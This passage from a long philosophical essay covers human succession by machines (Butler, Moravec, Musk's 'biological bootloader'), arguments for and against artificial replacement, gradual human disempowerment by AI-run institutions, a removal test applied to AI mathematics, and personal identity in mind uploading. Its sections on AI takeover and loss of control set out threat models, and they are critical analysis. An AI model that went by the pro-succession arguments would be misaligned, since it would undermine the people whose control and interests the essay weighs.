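| Inferiority | They share a world with far more capable minds | Loss of control, of economic role, or of both |
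| Integration | They become superintelligent themselves | None at first, possibly succession later |

Chalmers thought isolation would cut people off from progress. He doubted that inferiority could work, because the machines would run enormously faster than people, and he feared it would make human lives less significant. He preferred integration, in which humans would be the machines' peers.

But integration may also lead to replacement. Chalmers (2014) argued in *Mind Uploading* that people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems. They might replace the brain part by part or upload all of it. Someone who begins with an implant and ends without a biological brain has gone from augmentation to replacement, with no obvious moment when the change happened. Whether the result is still the same person is a separate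 question. If everyone did this, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, even if all the people involved believed they had survived.

### From Butler to Moravec

The succession view is much older than the computer. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the future novelist Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin among the Machines* to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving much faster than plants and animals. He wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" as masters of the Earth.

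Butler expected people to become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". They would survive, and probably live better than before, because machines would need humans to feed them, repair them and build new ones. A machine would therefore have no more reason to wipe out humans than a farmer has to wipe out sheep. But Butler noticed that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce, and people were already working hard to make that possible.

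He ended by demanding "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people were already enslaved. He was at least half joking (the letter also imagines a courtship between steam engines), but the argument about dependence is serious.

Moravec looked forward to the end of Butler's protection. In *Mind Children* (1988) he predicted that humanity would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He called this a genetic takeover. For most of history, genes carried nearly everything one generation passed to the next, but people now also pass on a huge body of culture. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can continue without human biology, and the takeover is complete. Moravec thought of the machines as children because they would inherit this culture.

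In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) described humans as the robots' parents and predicted "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". Robots would take over industry but, unlike human workers, would not spend wages in shops. He expected voters to tax the robot companies and pay everyone a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth".

Moravec proposed that people on Earth could improve themselves within broad human limits, but that anyone who went further should give up their legal standing as a human, including the vote, and settle in space. There they would mix with runaway companies, and after enough redesign nobody could easily tell which of these "Exes" had once been people. In his future, then, humans lose their economic role on Earth and are succeeded everywhere else. He also thought that more advanced beings might routinely eat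 humans who left Earth too late, a detail his admirers seldom mention.

### Musk's "biological bootloader"

A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and prepares it to run its main software. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* points out that the bootloader then has nothing left to do, even if the computer doesn't delete it. In August 2014, Elon Musk wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this looked increasingly probable. He repeated the observation in April 2025 but didn't say he hoped it was wrong.

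On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The post had more than five million views, and readers argued about what he meant. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes several replies. The AI critic Gary Marcus concluded that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also took Musk to be describing a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported more cautiously that Musk had recast an old warning as a possible success while still pointing to the risks of AI.

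Musk's later interviews support a milder reading than Marcus's. On 20 October he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that humans could not expect to keep final control over vastly more intelligent minds, according to a Chinese translation by 江流川. He expected such minds to treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without ruling them. In an interview released on 1 December, also translated by 江流川, he said that humans might be a bootloader but that he was on humanity's side, and that ideally superintelligence would protect people. He recalled falling out with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for caring whether humans came out on top.

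Together, these remarks describe humans losing control but still being alive. The October post is compatible with both that and extinction, because it defines success for the bootloader but leaves out what happens to the bootloader afterwards. Marcus read too much into one sentence. But a person who worried about being a bootloader in 2014 and calls it a success condition in 2026 has at least changed his tone about the same prediction.

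### Should humans want a successor?

Some people argue that artificial beings ought to replace humans. Shiller gave the philosophical case in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that people have a strong moral reason to make the world much better for future generations if doing so requires a comparatively small sacrifice. People may soon be able to create artificial beings with any physical and psychological traits they choose. Those beings could have better lives than humans do, so Shiller concludes that people should "engineer our extinction" and leave the planet's resources to them.

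The argument is harder to dismiss than its conclusion suggests. Most people accept that they should leave the world to others, and most parents would be glad if their children turned out happier and kinder than themselves. If artificial beings could suffer and rejoice as deeply as humans, it is not obvious why being made of silicon should count against them. The argument also doesn't require killing anyone, because people could have fewer children, and eventually none.

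In Faggella's interview *Martin Rees*, part of a series on what would make a "worthy successor" to humanity, the cosmologist Martin Rees describes humans as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new kind of intelligent design. He thinks humans should step aside, on the condition that the new minds are conscious.

Rees's condition is also the biggest practical problem for the succession view, because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine. If people died out in favour of machines that felt nothing, the machines' intelligent activity would benefit no one, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Waiting a century would do much less harm, because people could still hand over later.

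Shiller's argument also assumes that humans and their successors must compete for the same planet. Moravec's robots had the rest of the solar system, and only an extremely demanding ethics would require giving them the Earth as well. Shiller's argument also counts the happiness of beings who do not exist as a reason for existing people to disappear. Many philosophers doubt that, because an artificial being that nobody creates isn't deprived of anything. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that people should preserve it. They would consider a successor only if some other threat, such as an incurable virus, had already brought humans to the brink of extinction. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* finds the enthusiasm for a post-biological age more remarkable than the prediction of one, and blames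 that enthusiasm partly on the separation of science from reflection on what a good life is.

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) criticizes both people who want new machine minds to displace humanity and people who want to turn themselves into posthumans. The second group often presents itself as the humane alternative, since its successors would be transformed humans. Torres replies that this makes little difference to everyone who stays behind. In a world run by posthumans, ordinary people would be useless but would still consume land and energy that the posthumans could put to other uses, so Torres sees no reason to expect them to last long. Torres concludes that coexistence would lead to replacement even if its advocates don't want that.

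Torres raises a good challenge but is too sure of the answer. Being useless when resources are scarce does not always lead to extinction; people keep sanctuaries for elephants, for example. Posthumans might also behave better because they were once human, as Vinge hoped. Still, elephants have done badly on the whole, and people who hope to create posthumans should explain what would protect everyone else.

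Torres also objects that hardly any of the 8.3 billion people on Earth want digital beings to take over, and that enthusiasts have not thought through how a transition would unfold against most people's wishes. The claim of near-unanimity is rhetoric, but the objection about consent does not depend on it. The sacrifice would be as small as Shiller claims only if people agreed to it. If a majority refused, they would have to be forced or deceived, which would do enormous harm.

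A more moderate proposal concerns only power. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a case for handing many important decisions to AIs that would reflect carefully on ethics and revise their values as they did so. Its reasoning is that such AIs would make much better decisions than people, and that permanently fixing values close to today's would probably forfeit almost everything valuable the future could hold. One reader, whose comment Forethought published with the piece, would not trust the moral reasoning of a mind that had never faced real pain or the possibility of extinction, and had the same doubt about people who have spent their lives in an affluent bubble. Forethought's proposal would take control from humans deliberately and for moral reasons, but humans might also lose control without anyone deciding that they should.

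### How humans could lose control gradually

Butler thought that machines would treat people well for as long as they needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies much the same reasoning to institutions. It seeks to explain why economies, states and cultures serve people imperfectly but far better than they might. Part of the explanation is voting and consumer choice. The other part is that these systems cannot run without people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

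Firms pay workers because they need them. About 60% of American output goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. A worker can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because an employer wants her work. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages stop reaching most people. Firms then produce for whoever has money, which may be companies that AI systems run or the owners of AI systems.

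States need people's labour too, and their consent. Governments depend on taxes from productive citizens, on officials who carry out orders, and on a public that mostly obeys the law without being forced to. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Kulveit and colleagues draw on an argument they credit to the sociologist Charles Tilly, that this reliance pushed rulers to extend schooling and political rights. A government funded mainly by oil has less need to listen to its citizens. A government that taxed AI companies, and kept order with automated surveillance and weapons, would need neither its citizens' work nor their cooperation.

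Culture has a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on among themselves, a harmful idea can survive without healthy human believers.

This process can happen without any AI seeking power, through choices that each make sense to the person making them. A company that requires human approval for every decision loses business to a faster rival, and a state that keeps its human analysts worries about a neighbour that doesn't. Parents and employers stop investing in skills that machines seem likely to take over.

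People could try to use one system to repair another, but Kulveit and colleagues think this may only move the problem. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and gives every citizen a generous income. The income meets people's needs, but it also makes them dependent on a state that no longer relies on them for revenue. Companies enriched by AI can also spend more on lobbying against the tax.

The outcome could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks towards zero. They still vote, but politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain what the laws mean. In the absolute case, people cannot secure even food and energy, because richer bidders want the land. Only the absolute case would look like a disaster to the people in it. People in the relative case would find it hard to tell their situation from the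 imagined world in which voters are content and their machines leave them alone.

Kulveit and colleagues also present a simple model in which wages rise at first as AI spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers become more valuable while a few essential tasks still need them, but eventually too many workers compete for too few tasks. If the model is right, good wages in the early years don't show that wages will stay high. The model also makes the theory hard to test, because both rising and falling wages would fit it.

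### Objections and later work

Institutions often look after people they don't need. Pensioners rarely work and never serve in the army, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway has lived partly on oil for half a century and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. Moravec relied on this when he expected voters to protect their pensions however little they worked. These examples show that Kulveit and colleagues can't treat a state's dependence on its people as the only thing that keeps it decent. But pensioners and Norwegians live under governments whose officials, judges and police are all people, and no one has seen whether voting still works when machines do those jobs.

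Another objection is that AI systems that did what their users wanted would warn them about the danger and help them organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that every system could follow its instructions faithfully while the overall outcome drifted away from what people want, much as careful drivers can still produce a traffic jam. That answer is right, but it is weaker if ordinary people have advisers as capable as those of companies and governments, since drivers with good enough navigation can avoid a jam. Whether people have such advisers would depend largely on who could afford the best systems.

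*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms in two such scenarios and finds that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while humans gradually lose power. That assumption needs defending, because building AI takes chip factories, power stations and political calm, and a society whose members could no longer afford food might supply none of these. The decline might then stop itself, though only after doing great harm. The assumption is less of a problem for relative disempowerment, in which everything keeps running smoothly.

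*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models part of the scenario as a chain of events. Capable AI leads to widespread use, which pushes people out of paid work until they cannot meet their basic needs. The proposed remedies therefore come late in the chain, such as making sure that people's needs are met. That would prevent the absolute case but not the relative case, which it could even worsen by making people depend still more on whoever provided for them.

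By late 2026, the phrase had spread well beyond its original meaning. *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) applies it to students who let a chatbot think for them and to hikers stranded on a mountain after following an AI's route. Such individual dependence may make disempowerment easier, but a population of brilliant, self-reliant people could still lose its influence if no employer or government needed them.

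### A test for replacement

Comparing the pair's score with the AI's score alone can show when augmentation has become replacement. The difference is the human's contribution, which equals synergy when the AI is the better partner. If it is large and positive, the AI is augmenting the human. If it is zero, the AI has replaced the human, even if the human still holds the job. If it is negative, the AI would do better alone.

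Taking away the machine instead would show how dependent the person has become, not whether the machine has replaced them. A surgeon who cannot operate without her instruments may still be indispensable to the operation.

The trial has to last long enough to include rare events. Suppose a supervisor adds nothing on 999 days out of 1,000 but prevents a £10 million accident on the other day. She is worth £10,000 a day on average, yet she would have a 97% chance (0.999³⁰) of appearing useless in a 30-day trial.

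It also matters whether the test removes one person or all of them. If ten editors check the same machine translation, any one of them could leave without much harm, but errors might multiply if all ten left. In that case, human editors as a group would not be replaceable, even though each one is.

Finally, the test should count what people contribute to the work, not what they want from it, because everyone would pass if being a customer were enough. For example, a bridge is pointless if nobody crosses it, but the people who cross it did not help build it.

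Butler effectively applied the test to the whole species. He judged that if humanity vanished, the machines of 1863 would fare as badly as humans would without animals, or worse. Gradual disempowerment happens when one institution after another could lose its people and keep running as before.

The test also applies to a single person who has merged with machines in the way Kurzweil describes. If engineers could switch off the biological part and the remaining system thought just as well, the machine would have replaced the brain, however gradual the process had been.

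### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to apply the test because machines have advanced so far in it and a computer can check the results. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, was proved with AI. An internal OpenAI model then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the shape of four-dimensional spaces. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the six papers appeared on 4 December and that the model's main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

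Formalisation, which means rewriting a human proof so that a computer can check it, shows most clearly how many people are still needed. It used to take years. A team led by Georges Gonthier spent six years, until 2012, formalising the odd-order theorem, one part of the classification of finite simple groups. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, formalised the entire classification in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long, and the agents found mostly minor errors in it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that dozens of agents under a single researcher wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

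When one researcher works with dozens of agents, the result of the test depends on which people it removes. Without the researcher, the Fermat project would have lost its direction and perhaps never begun, so that person was still contributing, and AI had augmented their work. But AI had already replaced the team of colleagues such a project would once have needed, and the proof was no worse without them.

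Young mathematicians seem to have drawn the same conclusion. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October, and before the news about Riemann and Poincaré. The survey measures expectations, and worried people may have been more willing to answer. It cannot show that anyone has failed the removal test, since a university may dismiss people who contribute a great deal or keep people who contribute nothing.

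Human mathematicians still supply most of the famous questions. Riemann and Poincaré chose which questions to ask, and later generations judged them important. Someone also has to check that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because a computer can verify a proof of the wrong theorem. Both contributions matter, but neither requires many people, and machines may also learn to choose good questions.

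A deeper defence comes from William Thurston. His *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) argues that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding of mathematics rather than simply to produce proofs. On this view, a correct proof that nobody understands is unfinished work, and removing the humans would remove the purpose of mathematics. This is a persuasive reason for people to go on studying mathematics, but it gives them only the role of an audience. To pass the test, mathematicians would have to explain the new proofs to one another better than the machines can.

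As of December 2026, AI would be almost as good at finding difficult proofs and formalising known ones if most mathematicians stopped helping, but the loss would be greater if they all stopped asking questions.

### Why people may stay in place anyway

Even after a failed test, people can stay, because the law can reserve a role for them, as it does when it requires a licensed doctor to sign a prescription or a human jury to decide a case. Moravec saw no reason ever to give robots the vote, and he thought voting would be one of the few advantages people kept.

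A preference for humans can have the same effect. Chess fans still follow human champions whom a phone program could beat, because they want to see people play. A family may want a human priest at a funeral even if a machine would give a better sermon. Moravec expected nearly everyone to end up working to amuse other people. In such work the result of the test is different, because customers are paying partly for a human presence.

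Owners need not contribute anything. A shareholder who has never visited the factory receives the same dividend as one who designed it. People who own the machines can fail the test at every task and still be rich, but this doesn't help people who own nothing.

All of these protections need someone to uphold them. A reserved job depends on inspectors, a preference on customers with money to spend, and a property right on courts and police. If machines also do that work, humans keep their place only as long as the machines enforce human rules. Moravec's solution was to build the law into the robots' motives, so that they would not want to cheat. But he expected those laws to matter less among the companies that had moved into space, where they would redesign themselves without human voters to stop them.

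## Whether an enhanced person is still the same person, and still human

A person who becomes posthuman survives to enjoy it, whereas a person replaced by a posthuman is gone, even if the replacement has the same name and memories. To tell these outcomes apart, we have to know whether the individual at the end of the process is the one who began it. Whether that individual is still human is a separate question, though people often conflate the two. A woman who gradually gained abilities far beyond any human's might be the same person but no longer human, while an identical twin secretly swapped for her would be human but a different person.

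The word "same" adds to the confusion because it can mean either "exactly alike" or "one and the same thing". The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *The unimportance of identity*, points out that two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls. A ball that someone paints red looks different but is still the same ball. When people say that a friend came back from a war "a different person", they mean that he has changed, not that he died. Vinge doubts that a vastly greater mind would have much fellow-feeling with its former self, but this too is a kind of change that a person can survive.

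### What it takes to survive

On the biological view, people are animals, and a person survives for as long as the animal does. This fits the ordinary belief that everyone was once a foetus, even though a foetus has no memories or plans to carry forward. The view is less convincing about brain transplants. If surgeons moved Anna's brain into Beth's empty skull, the patient would wake up remembering Anna's life, yet on the biological view she would be Beth with a new brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* notes that defenders of the view generally admit that such examples weigh against it. They reply that a human animal seems to do all the thinking that a person does, so anyone who says the person is something else has to explain why there aren't two thinkers, the animal and the person.

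Most philosophers who have written about personal identity in the past century prefer some version of the psychological view, on which a later person is the same as an earlier one if her memories, beliefs and preferences derive from the earlier person's. Memory alone is not enough, as an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid shows. In 1785, he imagined a general who remembers capturing a flag as a young officer but has forgotten a flogging he got as a boy, which the officer still remembered. If memory determined identity, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy, which is impossible. Philosophers usually avoid this contradiction by counting overlapping links, so the general is the boy because the officer connects them. But this means that people can survive without keeping any of the memories they started with.

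Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, distinguishes a narrow and a wide version of the psychological view. On the narrow version, a continuing brain, or whatever the brain has turned into, must carry the mental life forward. On the wide version, any cause will do, including a scan that a computer reads.

Both versions have trouble with division. People can survive the loss of half the upper brain, so suppose surgeons put each half of Dave's into a different empty head. Both patients would have an equal claim to be Dave, but he cannot be both. Many philosophers therefore add a rule that a person survives only if no one else has an equal claim to be them. The rule implies that Dave lives if the surgeons destroy one half and dies if they save both. Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters. In his view, people have reason to want someone in the future to be psychologically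 connected to them, whether or not that someone is strictly them, and division provides two such people instead of one.

In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) found that 44% of the philosophers they surveyed accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 19% towards a biological one. But 54% of those who answered a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation thought it would be death, and only 28% survival. Some supporters of the psychological view presumably hold the narrow version, or doubt that a computer could be conscious.

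### One per cent a month

Chalmers argues that a person could survive an upload, using the example of a hypothetical man called Dave. Each month, engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that respond to every signal exactly as the old neurons did. After 100 months, no neurons are left.

Chalmers thinks Dave would stay conscious throughout, rather than become an unconscious machine that merely behaves like Dave. He finds both ways of losing consciousness very hard to believe. If Dave's consciousness vanished at a single step, replacing a tiny piece of his brain would have ended it entirely. If it faded, there would be a stage when he saw only in black and white, for example, but sincerely insisted that colours were as bright as ever, because the circuits would make him behave as before. Someone who thinks that only living tissue can be conscious will reply that Dave's consciousness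 would fade in just this way, without his noticing. Chalmers admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce consciousness, but adds that the same is true of neurons.

His argument about identity is simpler. Losing 1% of a brain to a perfect substitute does not turn anyone into someone else, so if Daveₙ is the man after n months,

Dave₀ = Dave₁ = Dave₂ = … = Dave₁₀₀.

The man with the silicon brain is therefore the original Dave. A critic who disagrees has to say that one of the steps killed Dave. But the engineers could divide that step into smaller ones, until the critic had to say that replacing a single neuron killed him.

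Gradually replacing Dave's neurons with chips may be a case of the heap puzzle, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, but removing enough of them does. Perhaps survival comes in degrees, and the engineers kill Dave very slowly. Chalmers replies that brains replace their matter all the time, so everyone would be dying in the same way. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the original atoms matter, but a weaker one to someone who cares about living cells, because natural turnover replaces molecules with others of the same kind and never turns a neuron into a chip.

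The case is also limited because the circuits do only what the neurons did, so Dave ends up no more intelligent than he was. Enhancement changes what a mind can do as well as what it runs on. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign of how they think, if it happened one component at a time and each stage was reasonably continuous with the one before. He argues for this much more briefly, and much depends on what counts as reasonably continuous.

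### The same replacement in one night

Now suppose that the engineers replace the whole brain in eight hours, at 1% every 4.8 minutes, which is about 9,000 times as fast as before. Chalmers sees no difference in principle between taking years and taking hours, provided that Dave stays conscious and the neurons are replaced a few at a time. He is inclined to say the same of an instant replacement, though with less confidence.

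Weber thinks the speed of replacement matters. A car that gets new parts over the years remains the same car, but if mechanics scrapped every part and built the same model from new ones in a day, the result would be a different car. He reasons that a lasting object has to help cause its own later states, and a new part can contribute to this only after it has worked alongside the old parts long enough to belong to the object.

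In his simple model, an object has 100 parts, and a new part takes three units of time to become established. If one part is new in each unit of time, 97% of the parts are established at any moment. At five new parts per unit the figure is 85%, and at ten it is 70%. In general, with r new parts per unit and k units for each to settle in, the established share is

1 − rk/100,

until it reaches zero.

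If a silicon neuron takes a week to become established, then at least 99% of Dave's brain is always established on the monthly schedule. On the overnight schedule, every part is still new in the morning, so by Weber's reasoning the man who wakes up is probably a replica. If a silicon neuron takes only a second, Dave is safe on either schedule. Nobody knows how long it would take, and it isn't clear what to measure, because the circuits are supposed to work perfectly from the start.

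The standard version of the biological view, as Weber notes, does not treat the brain as essential to the organism. Surprisingly, this means Dave survives even the overnight case, as long as the rest of his body stays alive. Whether the work took eight years or eight hours should matter no more than it would with an artificial heart. But if his mind were later transferred to a computer in a data centre, Dave would stay behind with his body, because on this view he is the organism.

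### A copy while the original lives

The last version of the case causes the most trouble for the view Kurzweil needs. A machine scans Dave's brain without harming it and uses the data to build a second, silicon Dave. Both men remember Dave's childhood, and each thinks he owns Dave's house.

Kurzweil compares a person to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water changes every moment, but the pattern can last for years. The brain's matter also changes, though less than he claims, since neurons generally keep their DNA for life. From this turnover, Kurzweil concludes in *15 year anniversary of the book the Singularity Is Near* that "all that persists is my pattern". If a person is a pattern, moving that pattern to better hardware need not harm the person.

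Kurzweil himself questioned whether a person would survive being copied or gradually replaced. In his contribution to Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002), he imagined a copy called Ray 2, who would remember having been Ray but would immediately begin a life of his own. Ray 2 is not Ray, so copying Ray and then destroying the original would be the end of Ray, however convincing the copy. Gradual replacement should also be the end of him, because it too leaves a new Ray and no old one, even though natural processes are already replacing him all the time.

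In *Future Minds*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2008) used this difficulty to object to radical enhancement. She describes an astronaut who travels by having a machine scan and destroy her brain, then send the data to another planet, where a second machine builds an identical one. If the scan had left the astronaut unharmed, the person on the planet plainly would not be her, because she would still be on Earth. Who a person is cannot depend on whether somebody else lives or dies, so the person on the planet is only a replica even when the original dies, and having the same pattern is not enough for survival. In Nautilus' *Would You Have Any Cosmetic Neurology Done?*, Schneider called uploading "suicide".

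Schneider then applied the point to a patient whose doctor replaces 1% of her neurons at each visit. By the end, the patient is made of new material, like the copy on the planet, so she too must be a replica. But no percentage could plausibly mark the change from patient to replica, so Schneider concluded that something is deeply wrong with the pattern view.

Schneider's argument from copies is powerful against uploading by scan but much weaker against gradual replacement. She and Chalmers consider the same hundred steps. He starts with a living patient and finds no fatal step, while she starts with a supposed replica and finds no step that could have produced it. The brain left by gradual replacement resembles a scanned copy's in material but not in history, and Weber thinks history decides whether the person survives. Weber accepts gradual uploading and rejects the sudden kind, a combination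 that Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, doubts anyone would hold.

If the pattern view is taken literally, the two Daves are one person in two places, just as two copies of *Moby-Dick* are the same book. Olson rejects this answer to the problem of copies because a pattern, like a number, never changes, whereas Dave falls asleep and wakes up. Dave can *have* a pattern, as every object does, but that does not show whether he could get into a computer.

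Olson also shows how odd the wide psychological view becomes. He imagines that two learned societies own a scan of Wittgenstein's brain. The Austrians want to bring Wittgenstein himself back to attract visitors. The British want only a replica to answer their long list of questions, because they feel he has suffered enough. Yet neither society could do anything different from the other to get the result it wants. The rule against rivals doesn't help. After Dave's harmless scan, two people continue his mental life, so the rule implies that neither is Dave and that the scan killed him. *Personal Identity and Uploading* (Walker, 2011) argues that uploading raises no harder questions of identity than the body swaps philosophers had discussed for decades.

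The table shows what each view implies about Dave, assuming that his body stays alive during the replacement and that the silicon brain is conscious.

| View | 1% a month | All in one night | Copy while the original lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Dave survives | Dave survives | Only the original is Dave |
| Psychological, narrow | Dave survives | Doubtful if the new parts need time to settle in | Only the original is Dave |
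| Psychological, wide, with no rivals allowed | Dave survives | Dave survives | Neither is Dave |
| Parfit | What matters survives | What matters survives | What matters survives twice |
| Kurzweil's pattern view, taken literally | Dave survives | Dave survives | Both are Dave |
| Schneider's objection | A replica by the end | A replica | Only the original is Dave |

Slow replacement has the widest support as a way of staying the same person, and disagreement grows as the process becomes more like copying. Parfit's (1987) view of copying is the hardest to live by. He granted that most people who were about to die while a replica lived on would think this nearly as bad as ordinary death, but he thought they were mistaken.

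*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* turns this disagreement against people who hope to become posthuman.

 

That paper argues that wanting to become posthuman makes sense only if identity is something beyond a person's physical and psychological features, because otherwise personal survival doesn't matter. But the usual reason for thinking a person could become posthuman, at least by uploading or neural implants, is that identity is nothing more than those features. A follower of Parfit could answer that people may care about a posthuman who continues their mental life without insisting that it is them. On that view, though, the weaker the connection between the person and the posthuman, the less it matters whether Dave becomes a posthuman or engineers make a new one, which brings back the debate about successors.

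### Three meanings of "human"

Biologists often treat a species as a population whose members can breed with one another. By that standard, a person with a brain implant is still human, because she can still have ordinary children. Even Dave, after 100 months, has human genes and a human body. Genetic changes could eventually create a new species, but only if the people who carried them could no longer have children with everyone else, and those changes might not make anyone smarter. An upload has no genes and does not belong to any species.

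"Human" can also refer to a set of capacities, such as reason, language and a sense of humour. If these are a minimum, a superhuman has them in abundance and is as human as anyone. If they come with an upper limit, whoever passes it stops being merely human. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, uses such a limit. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, by which he means a "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds the most any current human could attain without new technology. He lists three general central capacities:

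- healthspan, the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive;
- cognition, which includes memory and reasoning but also the appreciation of things like music and humour;
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people.

One greatly enhanced capacity is enough to make someone posthuman by this definition. A woman who stayed fit for 500 years but was never cleverer than her neighbours would qualify, and she would still be a member of *Homo sapiens*. Her change would not count as a singularity if a singularity requires superhuman intelligence.

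Finally, being human may mean living a certain kind of life, in which people grow up among others, depend on them, and work and love within limits that everyone shares. Someone could leave this life behind without changing species. In Bostrom's sketch of enhancement, a person's memory and concentration improve, and they spend their evenings playing saxophone in a jazz band instead of watching television. They used to spend weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends, but now they have new friends and discuss weightier subjects. By the age of 170, they enjoy music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to "bad Muzak", and speak a language for thoughts that no unaugmented human could have. This life sounds delightful, but the person no longer shares it with their old friends.

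### Could becoming posthuman be good for someone?

Bostrom claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive. He leaves aside the cost, the risks and the effects on society. His main argument is that people already value these capacities, since they see doctors, educate themselves and try to enjoy life more. He sees no reason the benefits should stop at the present human maximum. He is skeptical when people say they don't want to live longer than usual. In one survey he cites, only 27% wanted to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said that reaching that age would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and a life without alcohol, smoking or stress.

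Bostrom also argues that the range of possible posthuman lives is enormously larger than the range of human ones, so it probably contains great goods that nobody has imagined. It could equally contain horrors, and Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched. The argument is a reason to explore posthuman life, but not to assume that the first posthuman lives will be pleasant.

An enhancement benefits a person only if that person survives it. An ordinary person may agree that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than theirs, but to become Haydn they would have to lose their memories, goals and whole personality. Bostrom thinks a person could become posthuman without such losses. He says the case for survival is strongest if the changes come slowly, add abilities without removing old ones, and leave the person able to use the old ones from time to time. The person should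 also freely choose each step, keep their memories and many of their relationships and basic desires, and be able to see the change as part of their own life story. He doesn't insist on every condition, because nobody applies so strict a standard to people who emigrate or change religion.

He compares the change to growing up. Adults have far greater abilities than infants and remember nothing of infancy, yet nobody thinks growing up is a misfortune. If people normally matured into posthumans, someone who stopped at the present adult level would seem unlucky. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a great change must destroy the person. But an infant has no career or marriage to lose, and it has help from adults who have already grown up, whereas the first posthumans would have no such guides.

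### What Agar thinks people would lose

In *Humanity's End*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that people have a strong reason to remain human, because the value of some experiences is relative to the species that has them. He thinks that living for a thousand years or having an immense intellect would destroy values that give human lives their meaning. Agar objects to radical enhancement, which goes far beyond human limits, but not to all enhancement. He had defended a liberal form of positive eugenics in an earlier book, according to Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011).

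Schneider worries that nobody will be left to enjoy the enhancement. Agar's argument applies even if the person survives, because the survivor may no longer care about the things that made life worth improving. A woman who loves her husband and sings in the village choir might, after radical enhancement, find the choir tedious and her husband no more interesting to talk to than a toddler. She may be perfectly happy then, but when she decides whether to be enhanced, she still cares about her husband and the choir, not only about how satisfied she will be afterwards.

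One reply is that being human is not in itself a reason to stay human. People's interests depend partly on what they care about, and some people want to understand more than a human brain can. That distinguishes them from the clover in Bostrom's statement of the opposing view, which would not benefit from becoming a rhododendron. Agar also needs a line between moderate and radical enhancement. Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, describes Agar's position as an attempt to draw one, but any threshold raises the question of why the last step before it is harmless and the next one is not.

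The argument seems to me strongest where it concerns particular people.

The woman might keep her husband and her choir if they changed along with her. If she had nobody and disliked being human, Agar's argument would hardly apply to her. Bostrom accepts a version of this argument. If Mr Bloggs's deepest commitment is to Mrs Bloggs, and she very much wants him not to become posthuman, then becoming posthuman may be bad for him. But Bostrom regards this as a special case, since he thinks most people's commitments would survive the change. He may be too optimistic, because an enhanced person could find it easier to stay married than to stay interested in their spouse's conversation.

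### Small steps and sharp breaks

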